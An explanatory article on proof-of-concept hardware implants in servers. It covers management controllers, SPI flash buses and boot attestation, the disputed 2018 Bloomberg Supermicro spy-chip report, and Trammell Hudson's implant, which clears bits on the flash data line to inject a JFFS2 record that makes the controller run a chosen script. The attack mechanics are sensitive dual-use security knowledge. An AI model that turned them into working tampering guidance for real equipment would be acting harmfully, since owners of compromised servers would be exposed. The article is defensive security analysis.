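# Proof-of-concept hardware implants on server management controllers and flash buses

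## Management controllers, flash chips and attestation

A hardware implant is an electronic component added to finished or nearly finished equipment to change what it does without the owner's knowledge. Since 2016 security researchers have built implants and publicly shown them taking control of servers, firewalls and other equipment. The main demonstrations are Trammell Hudson's implant for a server's management controller, which he presented in 2018, and Monta Elkins's firewall implant of 2019, which cost roughly $200. Both exploit ordinary connections between parts on a circuit board. To judge them, readers need to know something about how a server starts, where its firmware (the software stored in a device's own memory chips) comes from, and which checks that firmware must pass.

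### What a management controller can reach

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC), a chip on the main board that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the server is off. Moore (2026), in *Lights Out*, describes it as a separate machine, with its own processor, memory, flash chip, Linux system and user accounts. It runs on standby power whenever the server has mains electricity, so it starts before the host (the server proper, with the processors that do the customer's work) and keeps running after the host shuts down, stopping only when the mains power is cut.

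In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, A. Theodore Markettos of the University of Cambridge looked up the BMC on one Supermicro server board and found an AST2400, made by the Taiwanese firm ASPEED. The chip has a single 400 MHz core and is about as powerful as a mobile phone from the mid-2000s. A BMC is valuable to an attacker because of how many things it connects to.

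Customers buy the BMC for some of those connections. It turns the host on and off and resets it. It relays the host's screen, keyboard and serial console, a text connection that technicians use to give the machine commands directly. It can also appear to the host as a USB drive, which lets administrators install an operating system remotely. These functions need a network connection, for which the BMC either has its own port or shares the host's.

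The BMC's access to the host's memory is a side effect of providing a remote screen. To do this, the BMC acts as a basic graphics card on PCI Express (PCIe), the fast bus inside the server. A device on that bus can often read and write the host's memory without involving the host's processor. Hudson's 2018 talk *Modchips of the State* lists this access among the BMC's normal capabilities, but its extent varies by model. On HPE's iLO 4 controller, Moore reports a 16 MB window into host memory. On Supermicro servers with ASPEED chips, the same access is harder to get, and the host can block it with an IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of memory each device can access.

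Many BMCs can also rewrite the host's firmware so that administrators can update it remotely. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers exploited flaws in a widely used BMC firmware package. Without adding hardware, they read and wrote the host's firmware chip from the BMC and disabled UEFI Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the host's operating system. NVIDIA's DGX H100 AI server also relies on a BMC.

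On many servers, the BMC shares a slow bus, the low pin count (LPC) bus, with the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and records which firmware ran. The NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers could use a BMC to disable both the TPM and UEFI Secure Boot (NSA, 2023). In *Much Ado About Hardware Implants*, Rob Wood of the security firm NCC Group called the BMC "the most privileged security domain in the system" and argued that whoever compromises it can compromise everything else (Wood, 2018). That is a fair description of the design but a slight overstatement for some machines, because models differ.

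### The SPI bus

A BMC's firmware is usually stored outside the BMC on an SPI flash chip, a small memory chip that keeps its contents without power and sends them to the processor over a simple serial connection, the SPI bus. Macronix's datasheet *MX25L25635F* (2016) describes a typical chip, the one Hudson cites in explaining his implant. It holds 32 MiB.

The flash bus uses four signals. The clock (SCLK) sets the timing, normally one bit per cycle. Chip select (CS#) indicates that traffic on the shared wires is for the flash chip alone. Serial data in (SI) carries commands and addresses from the processor to the flash chip, and serial data out (SO) carries the stored contents back. Power and ground bring the total to six connections. Faster modes move two or four bits per cycle by using other pins as data lines.

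Microchip's *Data Read Accesses* describes the sequence for a read. The processor pulls chip select low, then sends an eight-bit read command and an address. The flash chip returns the byte at that address and continues with the bytes that follow while the clock runs. The processor ends the read by raising chip select. At the Macronix chip's top speed of 133 MHz, with one bit sent per clock cycle, reading the entire contents would take about two seconds.

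The exchange contains no signature or proof of origin. At each tick the processor reads the voltage on the data-out line as a 1 or a 0, whatever produced it, so at the level of the bus it cannot distinguish an altered bit from a true one. Hudson's implant is an interposer, a device between two chips that can read or change the data passing between them, and it sits only on the data-out line. Any protection has to come from checks the processor makes afterward on the data it received.

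### From power-on to a running system

OpenBMC, an open-source project that writes BMC software, documents the start-up in enough detail to follow. Other vendors' firmware differs in its particulars, though the Supermicro firmware that Hudson studied has much the same parts in much the same order. OpenBMC's *phosphor* build files divide a 32 MiB flash chip like this:

| Area of the flash chip | Size | Contents |
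|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 384 KiB | U-Boot, the first program to run |
| Bootloader settings | 128 KiB | Which system to start, and how |
| Kernel | 4,352 KiB | The core of Linux, compressed |
| Root file system | 23,808 KiB | Programs and fixed data, read-only |
| Writable area | 4,096 KiB | Settings and anything else that changes |

When the BMC receives power, its processor fetches the bootloader, U-Boot, from flash and runs it. U-Boot sets up the basic hardware and reads its settings. It then copies the compressed kernel, a small temporary file system and the device tree into memory, and hands control to the kernel. The device tree describes the hardware, including how the flash chip is partitioned.

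The kernel uses that description to start. Scripts in the temporary file system then find the chip's two remaining areas, the read-only file system and the writable one, and merge them so they look like a single set of files. systemd starts only after this merge. It launches and supervises the services administrators use, such as the remote console.

By default, OpenBMC overlays the writable area on the read-only one across the whole file system, so a file in the writable area is used instead of a read-only file with the same name. This lets a device with a locked system image store its network address, user accounts and login keys. It also means that 4 MiB of data that the BMC rewrites in ordinary use can affect how the other 28 MiB behave.

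### Secure boot, measured boot and attestation

Secure boot checks that firmware carries a valid signature before letting it run. The vendor signs the firmware with a private key, and the device holds the matching public key. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC* (Engel, 2019) describes how this works on a newer ASPEED chip. The factory burns public keys into write-once memory. At power-on, the chip's circuitry copies a small first loader from flash into internal memory and checks its signature against those keys. The first loader contains a second key, which it uses to check the full U-Boot, and U-Boot then checks the kernel, the temporary file system and the device tree.

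Reynolds later described a longer chain in *Security Working Group meeting*, notes from OpenBMC's security group dated February 2022, in which U-Boot also checks the read-only root file system. Neither account includes the writable area, which a vendor cannot sign in advance because its contents differ between machines and change from day to day.

Secure boot reached BMCs late and unevenly. In 2018 Wood wrote that HP had introduced it with its iLO 5 controller and that ASPEED's chips lacked it. ASPEED's AST2600 added hardware support, but OpenBMC gained support for signing the first loader only in 2023, and older ASPEED chips have no secure boot in hardware.

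Secure boot checks firmware inside the machine. Measured boot lets an owner with ten thousand servers find out remotely what each one is running. As each piece of firmware loads, the device computes a cryptographic hash of it and records the result to report later. A hash is a short number calculated from data of any length, and any change to the data gives a different number. For example, the common hash function SHA-256 gives a number beginning 2cf24dba in hexadecimal for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". A checker who expects the first value and receives the second knows that the input was different, but not what changed or why. The comparison works the same way for a 4 MiB kernel.

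The device usually keeps these hashes in the TPM, in registers that no software can set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend a register, which means replacing its value according to the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next piece of firmware),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. The final value thus depends on every piece of firmware and on the order in which the pieces loaded. Malicious code that starts late can add an entry of its own, but it cannot remove the entries that came before it.

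In attestation, a device sends a remote party a signed report of its identity and the hashes of its firmware, which the remote party compares with expected values. The report is signed with a key inside the device's TPM, so other software on the machine cannot forge it. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes such a procedure for network equipment. The vendor normally supplies the expected values, and the comparison is only as reliable as those values.

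Engel's design shows why a BMC might need both secure boot and measured boot. It optionally lets the owner replace the vendor's second key, and it lets a technician bypass some signature checks for repairs by moving a jumper on the board. Either feature would help an intruder. So when the owner can change keys, the first loader records in the TPM which key it found and how the jumper was set. A remote checker can then see from an attestation report whether the signature checks were on and whose key they used.

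Each check in the chain depends on an earlier one, back to the root of trust, the chip or circuit whose correctness is assumed. In the AST2600, this is the built-in circuitry together with the write-once keys. Some large companies prefer a separate chip. *Modchips of the State* reports that Google's Titan checks the contents of the SPI flash before the main processor leaves reset. Microsoft's Project Cerberus follows guidelines from the US standards agency NIST for protecting firmware against unauthorized changes, detecting them, and recovering afterward. IBM's engineers considered Titan for their BMC but decided against it to avoid adding hardware.

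All these mechanisms deal with firmware. An attestation report lists hashes rather than the parts on the board, so it can omit an added chip whose own code nobody measures.

### What counts as an implant

The opening definition requires an implant to be a component, to be added to finished or nearly finished equipment, and to change what the equipment does. Several related things meet only two of these conditions.

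Malicious firmware adds no new component, since the attacker rewrites the contents of an existing flash chip. Wood explains that an auditor can find the change by removing the chip and comparing its contents with a known good copy, but that this check would miss an interposer, which leaves the chip's contents untouched and alters the data on the way to the processor.

A counterfeit part replaces a component that the design calls for. The motive is generally money, and the counterfeiter wants the equipment to behave exactly as the buyer expects. The trade is routine. One company told Hudson that its assembly contractor was certain to load the machines with cheap parts unless a company representative was on site to supervise.

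Someone with access to a chip's design or fabrication could hide an extra circuit in the silicon. The board would then have the right number of chips in the right places, and the tampering would have happened long before the equipment was assembled. Unlike an implant, which requires access to a board, this attack requires a chip designer or chip factory to cooperate or be infiltrated.

An added device is an implant if it can alter data. A purely passive probe is not an implant, because it only monitors data and leaves the equipment working as before, though a secret one may do great harm. The same physical device can fall into either category, since an interposer that now only copies data may later be able to alter it.

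Some chips are hard to classify as either implants or counterfeits. Counterfeits of FTDI's USB-to-serial chips are common enough that Zeptobars, a group that photographs the insides of chips, compared one with the genuine part. The markings were identical, but the circuits inside were completely different. *Modchips of the State* points out that such a chip could contain any backdoor its maker liked, though Hudson names none that anyone has found. A fake chip with a backdoor would be an implant if an intruder soldered it onto a finished board in place of the genuine one, because it was added later to change how the equipment behaves. If the same chip arrived at the factory on an ordinary reel of parts, it would be a counterfeit with a circuit hidden in its silicon. The two finished boards could be identical, with no parts beyond those the design specifies.

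## Earlier implants and the 2018 Supermicro allegation

Until the end of 2013, most publicly known hardware implants were modchips, small circuits that owners soldered into game consoles to run homemade, imported or pirated games. On December 30 of that year, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published leaked pages from what appeared to be an internal catalog of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. The catalog was 50 pages long, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Catalog Reveals NSA Has Back Doors for Numerous Devices*. It came from a division called ANT, which made special tools for the agency's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, to use when ordinary hacking was not enough.

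Some of these tools were components added to the target's hardware. *Modchips of the State* highlights GODSURGE, an implant for Dell servers that reached the processor through JTAG, a standard debug port that lets engineers halt a processor and read or change its memory. FIREWALK was a small computer inside an Ethernet socket. Other entries, such as DEITYBOUNCE, were malicious firmware. The targets included equipment from Cisco, Juniper, Hewlett-Packard and Huawei, according to WILL's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the NSA installed implants through interdiction, in which staff intercepted shipments of equipment such as Cisco switches, opened the boxes, altered the contents, resealed them and sent them on to the buyer.

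The catalog only advertised the products, and nobody outside the agency had one to take apart. A group of hobbyists therefore started the NSA Playset, a project to rebuild many of the tools from open hardware and software. Outsiders could examine, reproduce and criticize what the group built.

### FitzPatrick's five implants

In *The Tao of Hardware, The Te of Implants* (2016), Joe FitzPatrick took the same approach to routers and industrial equipment. He described five devices and put their cost at a few dollars each.

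The first attached to the JTAG port of a board with an Intel Quark processor. It used SOLDERPEEK, a Playset rebuild of the NSA's FLUXBABBITT, which plays back a fixed script of JTAG commands and gets no feedback from the target. The script altered the running copy of getty, the Linux program that handles logins, so that it treated anyone logging in as authenticated. FitzPatrick had to work out beforehand exactly where in memory getty would be. The hardware can send JTAG commands to many kinds of processor, but each new target needs that analysis again.

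SLOTSCREAMER, also from the Playset, plugged into an expansion slot inside a router. It identified itself to the router's Linux system as a disk controller, which Linux already had a driver for. Linux then gave it direct access to memory, and it rewrote parts of the running kernel. A separate computer controlled the card over USB during the demonstration. FitzPatrick said a processor on the card could replace that computer, a modest extrapolation from what was demonstrated.

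Two more implants attacked programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that operate valves and machinery. In Siemens S7-200 and S7-1200 controllers, a microcontroller with a radio intercepted the signals between the logic board and the board that drives the outputs. It could force an output on or off when it received a radio command. Because it changed the signals after the software had produced them, the controller's program could not detect the change. FitzPatrick conceded that entering a guarded plant to fit such a device might be unrealistic, but he thought interdiction, or intercepting the equipment before delivery, was entirely conceivable.

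He built SOLDERPEEK into a dummy expansion module for a Phoenix Contact controller. The module touches the controller's JTAG port when someone plugs it in. Five seconds later, the implant overwrote the memory location that controls one of the outputs, which switched on a relay. The controller kept running, and its own program could still turn the relay on and off.

The fifth device was a $20 adapter for connecting a laptop to a display. Its manufacturer had left open the update function of an internal chip, so anyone could reprogram the adapter to act as a keyboard or storage device without opening the case. FitzPatrick counted it as an implant, but it contains no added component, so malicious firmware is a better description.

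Critics of such work call it "junk hacking" because the targets are cheap and poorly protected. FitzPatrick replied that expensive industrial devices are not much different, and that manufacturers usually leave JTAG enabled when they should disable it. His Siemens and Phoenix Contact examples support this for factory equipment. But none of the five devices attacked a server, a BMC or a BMC's flash chip, so in 2016 extending his argument to servers still relied on analogy.

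### What Bloomberg reported in October 2018

On October 4, 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that Chinese spies had planted malicious chips on server boards from Supermicro, a manufacturer based in San Jose, California. They described a chip not much bigger than a grain of rice that looked like a signal coupler, a common passive part, and was connected to the BMC. The added parts supposedly made the servers accept changes to their software and contact outside computers, according to Fox News' *DHS backs Apple, Amazon denial of China 'spy' chips report* (2018). Hudson quotes the main claims in *Modchips of the State*, together with the people on whom each one rested:

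| Claim | Whom the reporters cited |
|---|---|
| Testers found a chip that was not part of the boards' design, and Amazon reported it to US authorities | One person familiar with the process |
| Apple found malicious chips on Supermicro boards in summer 2015 and told the FBI | Three senior Apple insiders |
| The operation affected almost 30 companies, including a major bank and government contractors | One official |
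| In one case the chips were thin enough to lie between the layers of the board | One person who had seen pictures of them |
| Operatives from a unit of China's People's Liberation Army inserted the chips during manufacturing | Two officials |

The reporters added that Apple had dropped Supermicro in 2016, citing unrelated reasons, and that Amazon had searched its whole network and found more of the chips in a Beijing data center. Wood summarizes related Bloomberg articles, which alleged that attackers had put a backdoor into network card firmware updates in 2015 and that implants had turned up inside network connectors.

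Bloomberg defended the story by saying that 17 sources had confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks", as quoted in Fortune's *Apple Demands Bloomberg Retract Chinese Hardware Hacking Story* (2018). That wording does not specify how many of the 17 knew anything about a chip. All were anonymous, and the security journalist Brian Krebs (2018) observed the next day that nobody else had corroborated the report. The article also did not include a photograph of a real implant. According to an identification that FitzPatrick relayed on his site, Securing Hardware, the part in the article's illustration was a radio component from a mobile phone.

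### The denials

Apple (2018) replied the same day that it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was under no gag order. Bloomberg had reported that about 7,000 Supermicro servers handled data for Topsy, a search company that Apple owned, but Apple put the number at roughly 2,000. Apple's best guess was that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident in which it found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in a lab. According to Gizmodo Australia, an engineer who took part in Apple's internal search complained that the investigators had received no chip, board or email to examine.

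Steve Schmidt, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, denied the allegation in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article*. The servers at issue belonged to Elemental, which Amazon bought in 2015. Schmidt wrote that the one outside security report Amazon commissioned before the purchase identified no problem with chips or hardware. Bloomberg had also suggested that Amazon sold its Beijing equipment to a Chinese partner, Sinnet, to get rid of the tainted servers. Schmidt answered that Sinnet had owned and run those data centers from the start and that new Chinese regulations had required the sale.

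Supermicro's *CEO letter* (2018), sent to customers and dated October 18, denied the story. It said that no one had shown the company a board with an unauthorized chip and that no government agency had told it one existed. Supermicro later hired an investigations firm, which found no malicious hardware on its boards, according to TechRadar's *Super Micro says no evidence of malicious hardware in its products*. This finding is evidence against a campaign that altered boards in bulk, but weaker evidence against one that altered a few boards for selected customers, because the firm might never have examined any of those boards.

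Government officials were more guarded than the companies. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies' statements, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. At a Senate hearing on October 10, Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen testified that her department had no evidence supporting the article. FBI Director Christopher Wray told the senators to "be careful what you read" but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is 'very real' regardless of Bloomberg story*. PYMNTS reported that he added that nobody should take his remark to imply that there was one. Rob Joyce of the NSA worried that people were "chasing shadows". Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats had seen no evidence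 either, but he told CyberScoop that "we're not taking anything for granted" (*Coats*, 2018).

Most of these official statements would be true even if the chips existed and the agencies had not found them. Apple and Amazon, however, directly contradicted the story by denying specific events, such as a report to the FBI and a search of Amazon's network. Those events would have left records, and many employees would have known about them. If Bloomberg was right about them, both companies published detailed false statements.

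In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2018) similarly concluded at the end of November that the attack was plausible but the story was untrue. He argued that anyone who put chips on large numbers of boards would have left plenty to find, and that a photograph would have surfaced by then.

### The 2021 follow-up

Robertson and Riley returned to the subject in an article on February 12, 2021. As quoted by Tsai (2021) in *The Long Hack*, the article presented the 2018 report as one part of a longer history in which US officials had watched China tamper with Supermicro products. It cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials and described an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012, in which agents used warrants to monitor the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain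 Attack on Computer Systems*, relayed the new account as fact, although he had not believed the story in 2018.

Vumetric's *Supermicro spy chips, the sequel* (2021) lists the three incidents on which the article rested. In 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of its computers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that handle startup. In 2014 Intel discovered that Chinese hackers had entered its network through a server that fetched malware from a supplier's update site. In 2015 the FBI warned several companies. The first two incidents, as described, involved malicious code and no added component, so only the FBI's warning could bear on the 2018 claim of a hardware implant.

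Supermicro (2021) called Bloomberg's follow-up article a mishmash of old and inaccurate allegations. It quoted the NSA as telling Bloomberg that it "cannot confirm that this incident" or the response to it ever occurred. Robert Hackett (2021) was also unconvinced in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*. The sequel cited more witnesses than the original but still provided no altered board, no chip and no photograph of one, so as of early 2021, more than two years after the first report, outside experts had no physical evidence to examine.

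### Supermicro's argument that it could not be done

In its letter of October 2018, Supermicro denied the allegation and also argued, under the heading "Technical Implausibility", that nobody could have carried out the attack during manufacturing, whatever Bloomberg's sources had seen. This argument was useful because people without access to Apple's servers or the FBI's files could check it.

Supermicro treats its board designs as trade secrets and divides them so that each contractor receives only the portion it needs and no employee or team can see the whole. The company argued in the letter that an outsider would therefore lack "pin-to-pin knowledge", a complete picture of what connects to what, and that without this knowledge it would be "virtually impossible" to install and power a device that communicated effectively with the BMC.

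Supermicro also wrote in the letter that the boards are complex, with many layers of circuitry, and that a board with an unauthorized part would be highly unlikely to work properly.

Supermicro also inspects the layout and components at the beginning and end of each manufacturing stage, both by eye and by machine. It keeps its own employees at the assembly contractors and occasionally uses X-ray scans. If one contractor changed its portion of the design, it would no longer match the others.

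**Secrecy and complete knowledge.** Markettos published his analysis in Light Blue Touchpaper on October 5, two weeks before the letter, but his method still undermines the letter's premise. He used Bloomberg's pictures, a public manual and a firmware file from Supermicro's website to identify the board, its BMC, the probable size of its flash chip and the operating system the BMC ran. FitzPatrick had done much the same a year earlier with a photograph of a server board. He took a few minutes to identify the BMC and the likely flash chips and to rank four attacks, in a note that he dates to September 2017 and reproduces on Securing Hardware. He ranked altering the BMC's firmware first, altering the host's firmware second, a device that changes data on its way from the flash chip third, and a device that uses a debug connection fourth.

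Both men could do this because server manufacturers buy standard parts with public documentation. An interposer only has to work with the two chips it sits between, so this kind of attacker does not need the rest of the board's design, which Supermicro protects by compartmentalizing it.

Such an implant might not need to be very complex. Wood describes an interposer that passes most of the flash traffic through unchanged and replaces only selected data, so the BMC works normally apart from the attacker's additions. Markettos thought that even a fairly crude chip might be enough. The BMC's bootloader has an option to load its operating system over the network, so a small change could make it load one chosen by the attacker. He called it "a substantial if" whether Supermicro had enabled that option.

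Wood acknowledged that secure boot would stop a simple interposer. He pointed to a common exception, the check-to-use gap, in which a device verifies data and reads it again later, so the data can change in between. An interposer can supply the genuine firmware for the first reading and the altered version for the second. NCC Group had already built tools that do this, but Wood did not report using them on a Supermicro board. He argued that such a device could be made small enough to hide, based on the size of microcontrollers on sale rather than on an implant he had made.

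The premise about factory checks held up best. Markettos accepted that adding an implant at the factory would require changing both the board design and the robotic assembly process. Wood reasoned that if an attacker altered the design before fabrication, almost no one without the original design files would notice. But Supermicro has those files and claimed to compare boards against them. Hudson rejected the letter's technical claims but agreed with the company that attacking the production line would be very difficult, particularly if the aim was to reach only a few customers.

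FitzPatrick ran into the same difficulty when he tried to plan the operation as an attacker would. He considered cost and concealment solved problems, but he had no answer for targeting. A chip added during manufacturing goes to every buyer of that board, and if ten million boards contacted one server, everyone would notice. Interdiction avoids this by altering only the target's machines. Interdiction also falls outside the letter, which deals with manufacturing and gives no assurance about finished servers in transit to customers.

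### Possible, and still doubtful

The three experts who thought an implant was feasible did not conclude from this that the report was true. Markettos, the most favorable of them, wrote that the story "seems to pass the sniff test". He was judging whether the described mechanism made sense, and he also wrote that there were few facts and much supposition.

Wood said "we do not know" whether it had happened, but most of his remarks lean toward no. Such malware has to contact its controllers, and he expected companies with security teams as large as Apple's and Amazon's to catch that traffic immediately, though he allowed that a backdoor might stay silent until someone activated it. He thought the supposed implants in network connectors were most likely ordinary signal-conditioning parts that someone had misidentified. He had often found tampering in his own factory investigations, but the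 motive was profit, through theft, counterfeiting or the resale of used parts as new. He also mentioned speculation that the reporters had mixed up their story with others about bad firmware updates.

Bloomberg had named FitzPatrick in the article as an expert, but he doubted the story. Fortune's *Cyber Saturday Doubts Swirl Around Bloomberg's China Chip Hack Report* (2018) reported that he had told interviewers he found it implausible. On his own site he wrote that he was "confident there's some truth to the story" but suspected that technical details had changed as they passed from person to person. His main objection was that malicious BMC firmware could do most of what Bloomberg described, just as stealthily and at far lower cost, without leaving physical evidence. A careful attacker might still prefer hardware, to get past the flash-chip audit that Wood described. FitzPatrick thought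 the affair might prove to be another ANT catalog or another BadBIOS, a 2013 report of extraordinary malware that nobody could confirm.

Further analysis of the article could not settle which it was. Supermicro's claim about complete board knowledge was easier to test, because one working device built without the secret designs would refute it. Hudson, who had built such a device, called the claim inaccurate in December 2018.

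## Hudson's implant on the management controller's flash line

Trammell Hudson presented his implant on December 27, 2018, at 35C3, the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association (CCC, 2018). He had helped create Thunderstrike, a firmware attack on Apple's MacBooks. On the defensive side, he co-led LinuxBoot, a project to replace much of a server's proprietary firmware with Linux.

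Bloomberg's article caught Hudson's attention partly because its illustration marked a spot on the BMC's flash bus. In the write-up of *Modchips of the State*, he says he would have chosen the same spot, and he took this as a sign that someone with technical knowledge had reviewed the article. The congress's abstract for *Modchips of the State* promised a proof of concept with "similar capabilities" to the alleged chip. Hudson's device attacked the BMC by the route Bloomberg described, but the capabilities he demonstrated were much more modest than those of the alleged chip.

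### One wire out of six

The part in Bloomberg's picture had six pins, and Markettos assumed in Light Blue Touchpaper that an attacker would use them for the flash chip's six connections. Hudson set himself the harder problem of using only the data-out line. On the board he studied, this line runs from the flash chip to the BMC through a small resistor, which his implant replaces. The implant has no connection to power, ground, the clock, chip select, or the line that carries commands and addresses.

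Hudson chose this constraint deliberately. When an audience member asked, he agreed that another source of power would allow more arbitrary changes, but he wanted an attacker to be able to swap one part for another without changing anything else on the board. He thought the swap would take seconds, which would suit someone who has intercepted a shipment and has to send it on quickly. The prototype was not yet a one-for-one replacement. It was slightly larger than the resistor where it clicked onto the board, and its working circuitry was an FPGA (a chip that a user can configure to behave like a custom circuit) that hung off to one side.

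With no power supply, the implant has to run on the small current that already flows from the flash chip to the BMC. Hudson compares this to the chips in contactless cards, which store enough charge to keep running while they briefly short-circuit the antenna that feeds them. He doesn't give a figure for the power available on the data line or say whether the prototype's FPGA ran on that power alone, so parasitic power is best treated as part of his design rather than something he clearly demonstrated.

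The clock is easier to replace. Without a clock signal, a device on the line detects only changes in voltage, and a long high stretch could be three ones or thirty. The implant works out the clock period from the shortest pulses, which last one cycle and occur when a single 1 falls between two 0s or a single 0 between two 1s. If the shortest pulse lasts 50 nanoseconds, the clock is running at 20 MHz, and a line that stays high for 400 nanoseconds has carried eight ones. Firmware contains plenty of these short pulses, and Hudson found that clock speeds vary little in practice, so the implant can recover the clock and then the data.

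Hudson's implant has to infer from the passing data when the BMC is reading the flash chip and which part it is reading, because the implant isn't connected to the chip select or address line. It looks for recognizable points in the data, such as the fixed headers that mark the beginning of certain records. A reader commenting on Markettos's article suggested that the BMC's startup was probably so predictable that an implant could find its place by counting clock cycles from the start of each read. That method requires connections to the clock and chip select, which Hudson's implant lacks.

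Those workarounds let the implant follow what the BMC is reading. Changing that data is harder, and the missing power connection limits this in a way Hudson's design does not overcome.

### Turning ones into zeros

An implant in the middle of the data-out line can turn 1 bits into 0 bits, but not the reverse. The flash chip supplies the line's voltage, which is high for a 1 and low for a 0. If the implant breaks the connection while the chip is sending a 1, the BMC reads a 0, presumably because nothing is holding the voltage up at the BMC's end. To turn a 0 into a 1, the implant would have to raise the voltage while the flash chip is holding it low, and it has no power supply to do that.

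A powered implant could do both. Another of Markettos's readers, a hardware design engineer, objected that an implant wired alongside the flash chip would not work, because the two chips would drive the same line at once. Markettos replied that the implant could override the flash chip by driving the line with a larger current. Hudson avoids the conflict by putting his device between the flash chip and the management controller, where it can cut the flash chip off, but this means all his edits go in one direction.

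For example, computers commonly store the letter "w" as 01110111 and the letter "e" as 01100101. The implant can turn "w" into "e" by clearing two bits, but it cannot reverse the change because that would require setting them.

Hudson does not put numbers on the restriction, but the calculation is short. Suppose that the flash chip sends a random bit and the attacker wants the BMC to receive some other random bit. There are four equally likely combinations. The attacker succeeds if the two bits already match (0 and 0, or 1 and 1) or if a 1 has to become a 0, and fails only if a 0 has to become a 1. The chance of success is 3/4 for one bit, and for a byte of eight bits it is

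(3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.10,

or about 10%. Every further byte multiplies the chance by another tenth. For 100 bytes, roughly the length of a very short script, it is

(3/4)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Looking for a better spot does not help, because a 32 MiB chip has about 34 million possible starting points and the odds that any of them fits are still less than 10⁻⁹².

This calculation rules out writing a new program over random-looking data, but it assumes that the attacker needs one exact sequence of bytes. A real attacker would have more freedom, because they could often download the genuine firmware and search it in advance for places where a small change to ordinary code happens to work. A particular four-byte instruction would fit about one random location in 10,000, and clearing a single bit in the right instruction might change which path the program takes. Markettos's idea of diverting the BMC to load its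 system over the network relied on a modest change of this general kind. Hudson said that useful changes to the bootloader were difficult, but did not say they were impossible.

An erased byte is the exception. All eight of its bits are ones, so the implant can turn it into any byte value by clearing the right bits. The chance of success is 100%, even for a hundred erased bytes in a row.

### The empty part of the settings area

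David Woodhouse explains in *JFFS* that every bit in an erased flash chip is a 1 and that a write can only clear bits to 0. To get a 1 back, the chip has to erase a whole block. Hudson's implant can likewise only change 1s to 0s, so as blank data travels from the flash to the BMC, the implant can turn it into anything the BMC could have written there.

The attacker still needs a blank region whose contents the BMC will act on. Hudson went through the areas of the Supermicro firmware one by one:

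| Area | Contents | What the implant would face |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | Program code | A mix of ones and zeros, and a signature check on some BMC chips |
| Kernel | Compressed program | Nearly equal numbers of ones and zeros, and a checksum |
| Root file system | Compressed files | A mix of ones and zeros |
| Settings area | Files that the BMC can rewrite | About 3 MB, mostly empty and therefore all ones |

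Compression removes regular patterns, so compressed data looks random and the arithmetic applies to it. Changing one line of a compressed file also usually changes much of the compressed data after it, so the attacker needs a long run of favorable bits rather than a few. If the BMC checks a signature on the firmware, any change makes the check fail, however favorable the bits are.

That leaves the settings area, which in the Supermicro firmware uses JFFS2, a file system for flash memory whose design Woodhouse describes. JFFS2 is a kind of log. When a program changes a file, JFFS2 writes a new record with a higher version number into blank space instead of editing the old one, and then ignores whatever the new record has replaced. When the BMC starts, its kernel reads through the area and works out from the records which files exist and what they contain.

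This suits Hudson's implant well. The implant only has to make a new record of a file appear in the blank space, and the kernel will treat that record as the latest version. It does not have to alter the existing record, which would contain both ones and zeros.

JFFS2 uses checksums to protect its records against accidental corruption. Woodhouse recounts that the developers added one to the header after finding that an interrupted erase could leave data that looked like a genuine record of an unknown type. But a checksum involves no secret key, so anyone who can write a whole record can also calculate its checksum. A signature would be a real obstacle, but vendors cannot sign the settings area in advance, and Hudson told a questioner that the attack would work just as well on a BMC with signed firmware.

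The file system also helps the implant find its place in the data. Every record begins with the same two-byte marker, followed by the record's type, its length and a checksum. In 28 MiB of random-looking data, those two bytes would appear by chance about 450 times, so a dependable implant would have to check more of the header. The kernel makes this easier by reading most of the area in order, which gives the implant a long stretch of consecutive data to follow.

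Hudson's implant waits for the settings area to pass along the flash line and replaces part of the blank space with a new record. The record contains a short script with the same name as a network configuration file that the BMC's startup scripts run. At that step, the BMC runs Hudson's script instead of the original.

The method depends on details that an owner could change without knowing that an implant was there. If the settings area were full, the implant would have no run of ones to work with. Hudson also notes that the implant might stop working if the layout of the flash contents changed much from the version it was built for, as it might in a major firmware update. In a reply under his article, Markettos wrote that implants in general would survive a firmware update, unlike malicious firmware installed at the factory, but only if the software they modify did not change too drastically.

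### What ran, and how often

Hudson had not brought a Supermicro board to the congress, so he gave the live demonstration in QEMU, a software emulator, using a version that Keno Fischer had modified to imitate the BMC on a Supermicro X11 board. The screen was split between the implant's messages and the BMC's serial console. The kernel loaded, a message from the implant showed that it was active, and the BMC continued its setup. The BMC then ran the substituted script, which printed a message on the console.

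The script did nothing else, such as contacting another computer, reading the host's memory or altering the host's firmware. The message shows that during startup the BMC ran code that Hudson had chosen, and an attacker who can run code there could try to use the BMC's other connections. Hudson did not demonstrate those further steps, which are inferences from what BMCs can generally do. The abstract's phrase about similar capabilities therefore describes what such an implant might lead to.

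Hudson also said he had made the attack work on real hardware, though much less often. His figures changed between the talk and the write-up:

| Version | Success rate in the talk | Success rate in the write-up |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated | 2 in 3 | About 1 in 2 |
| Hardware | 1 in 8 | About 1 in 80 |

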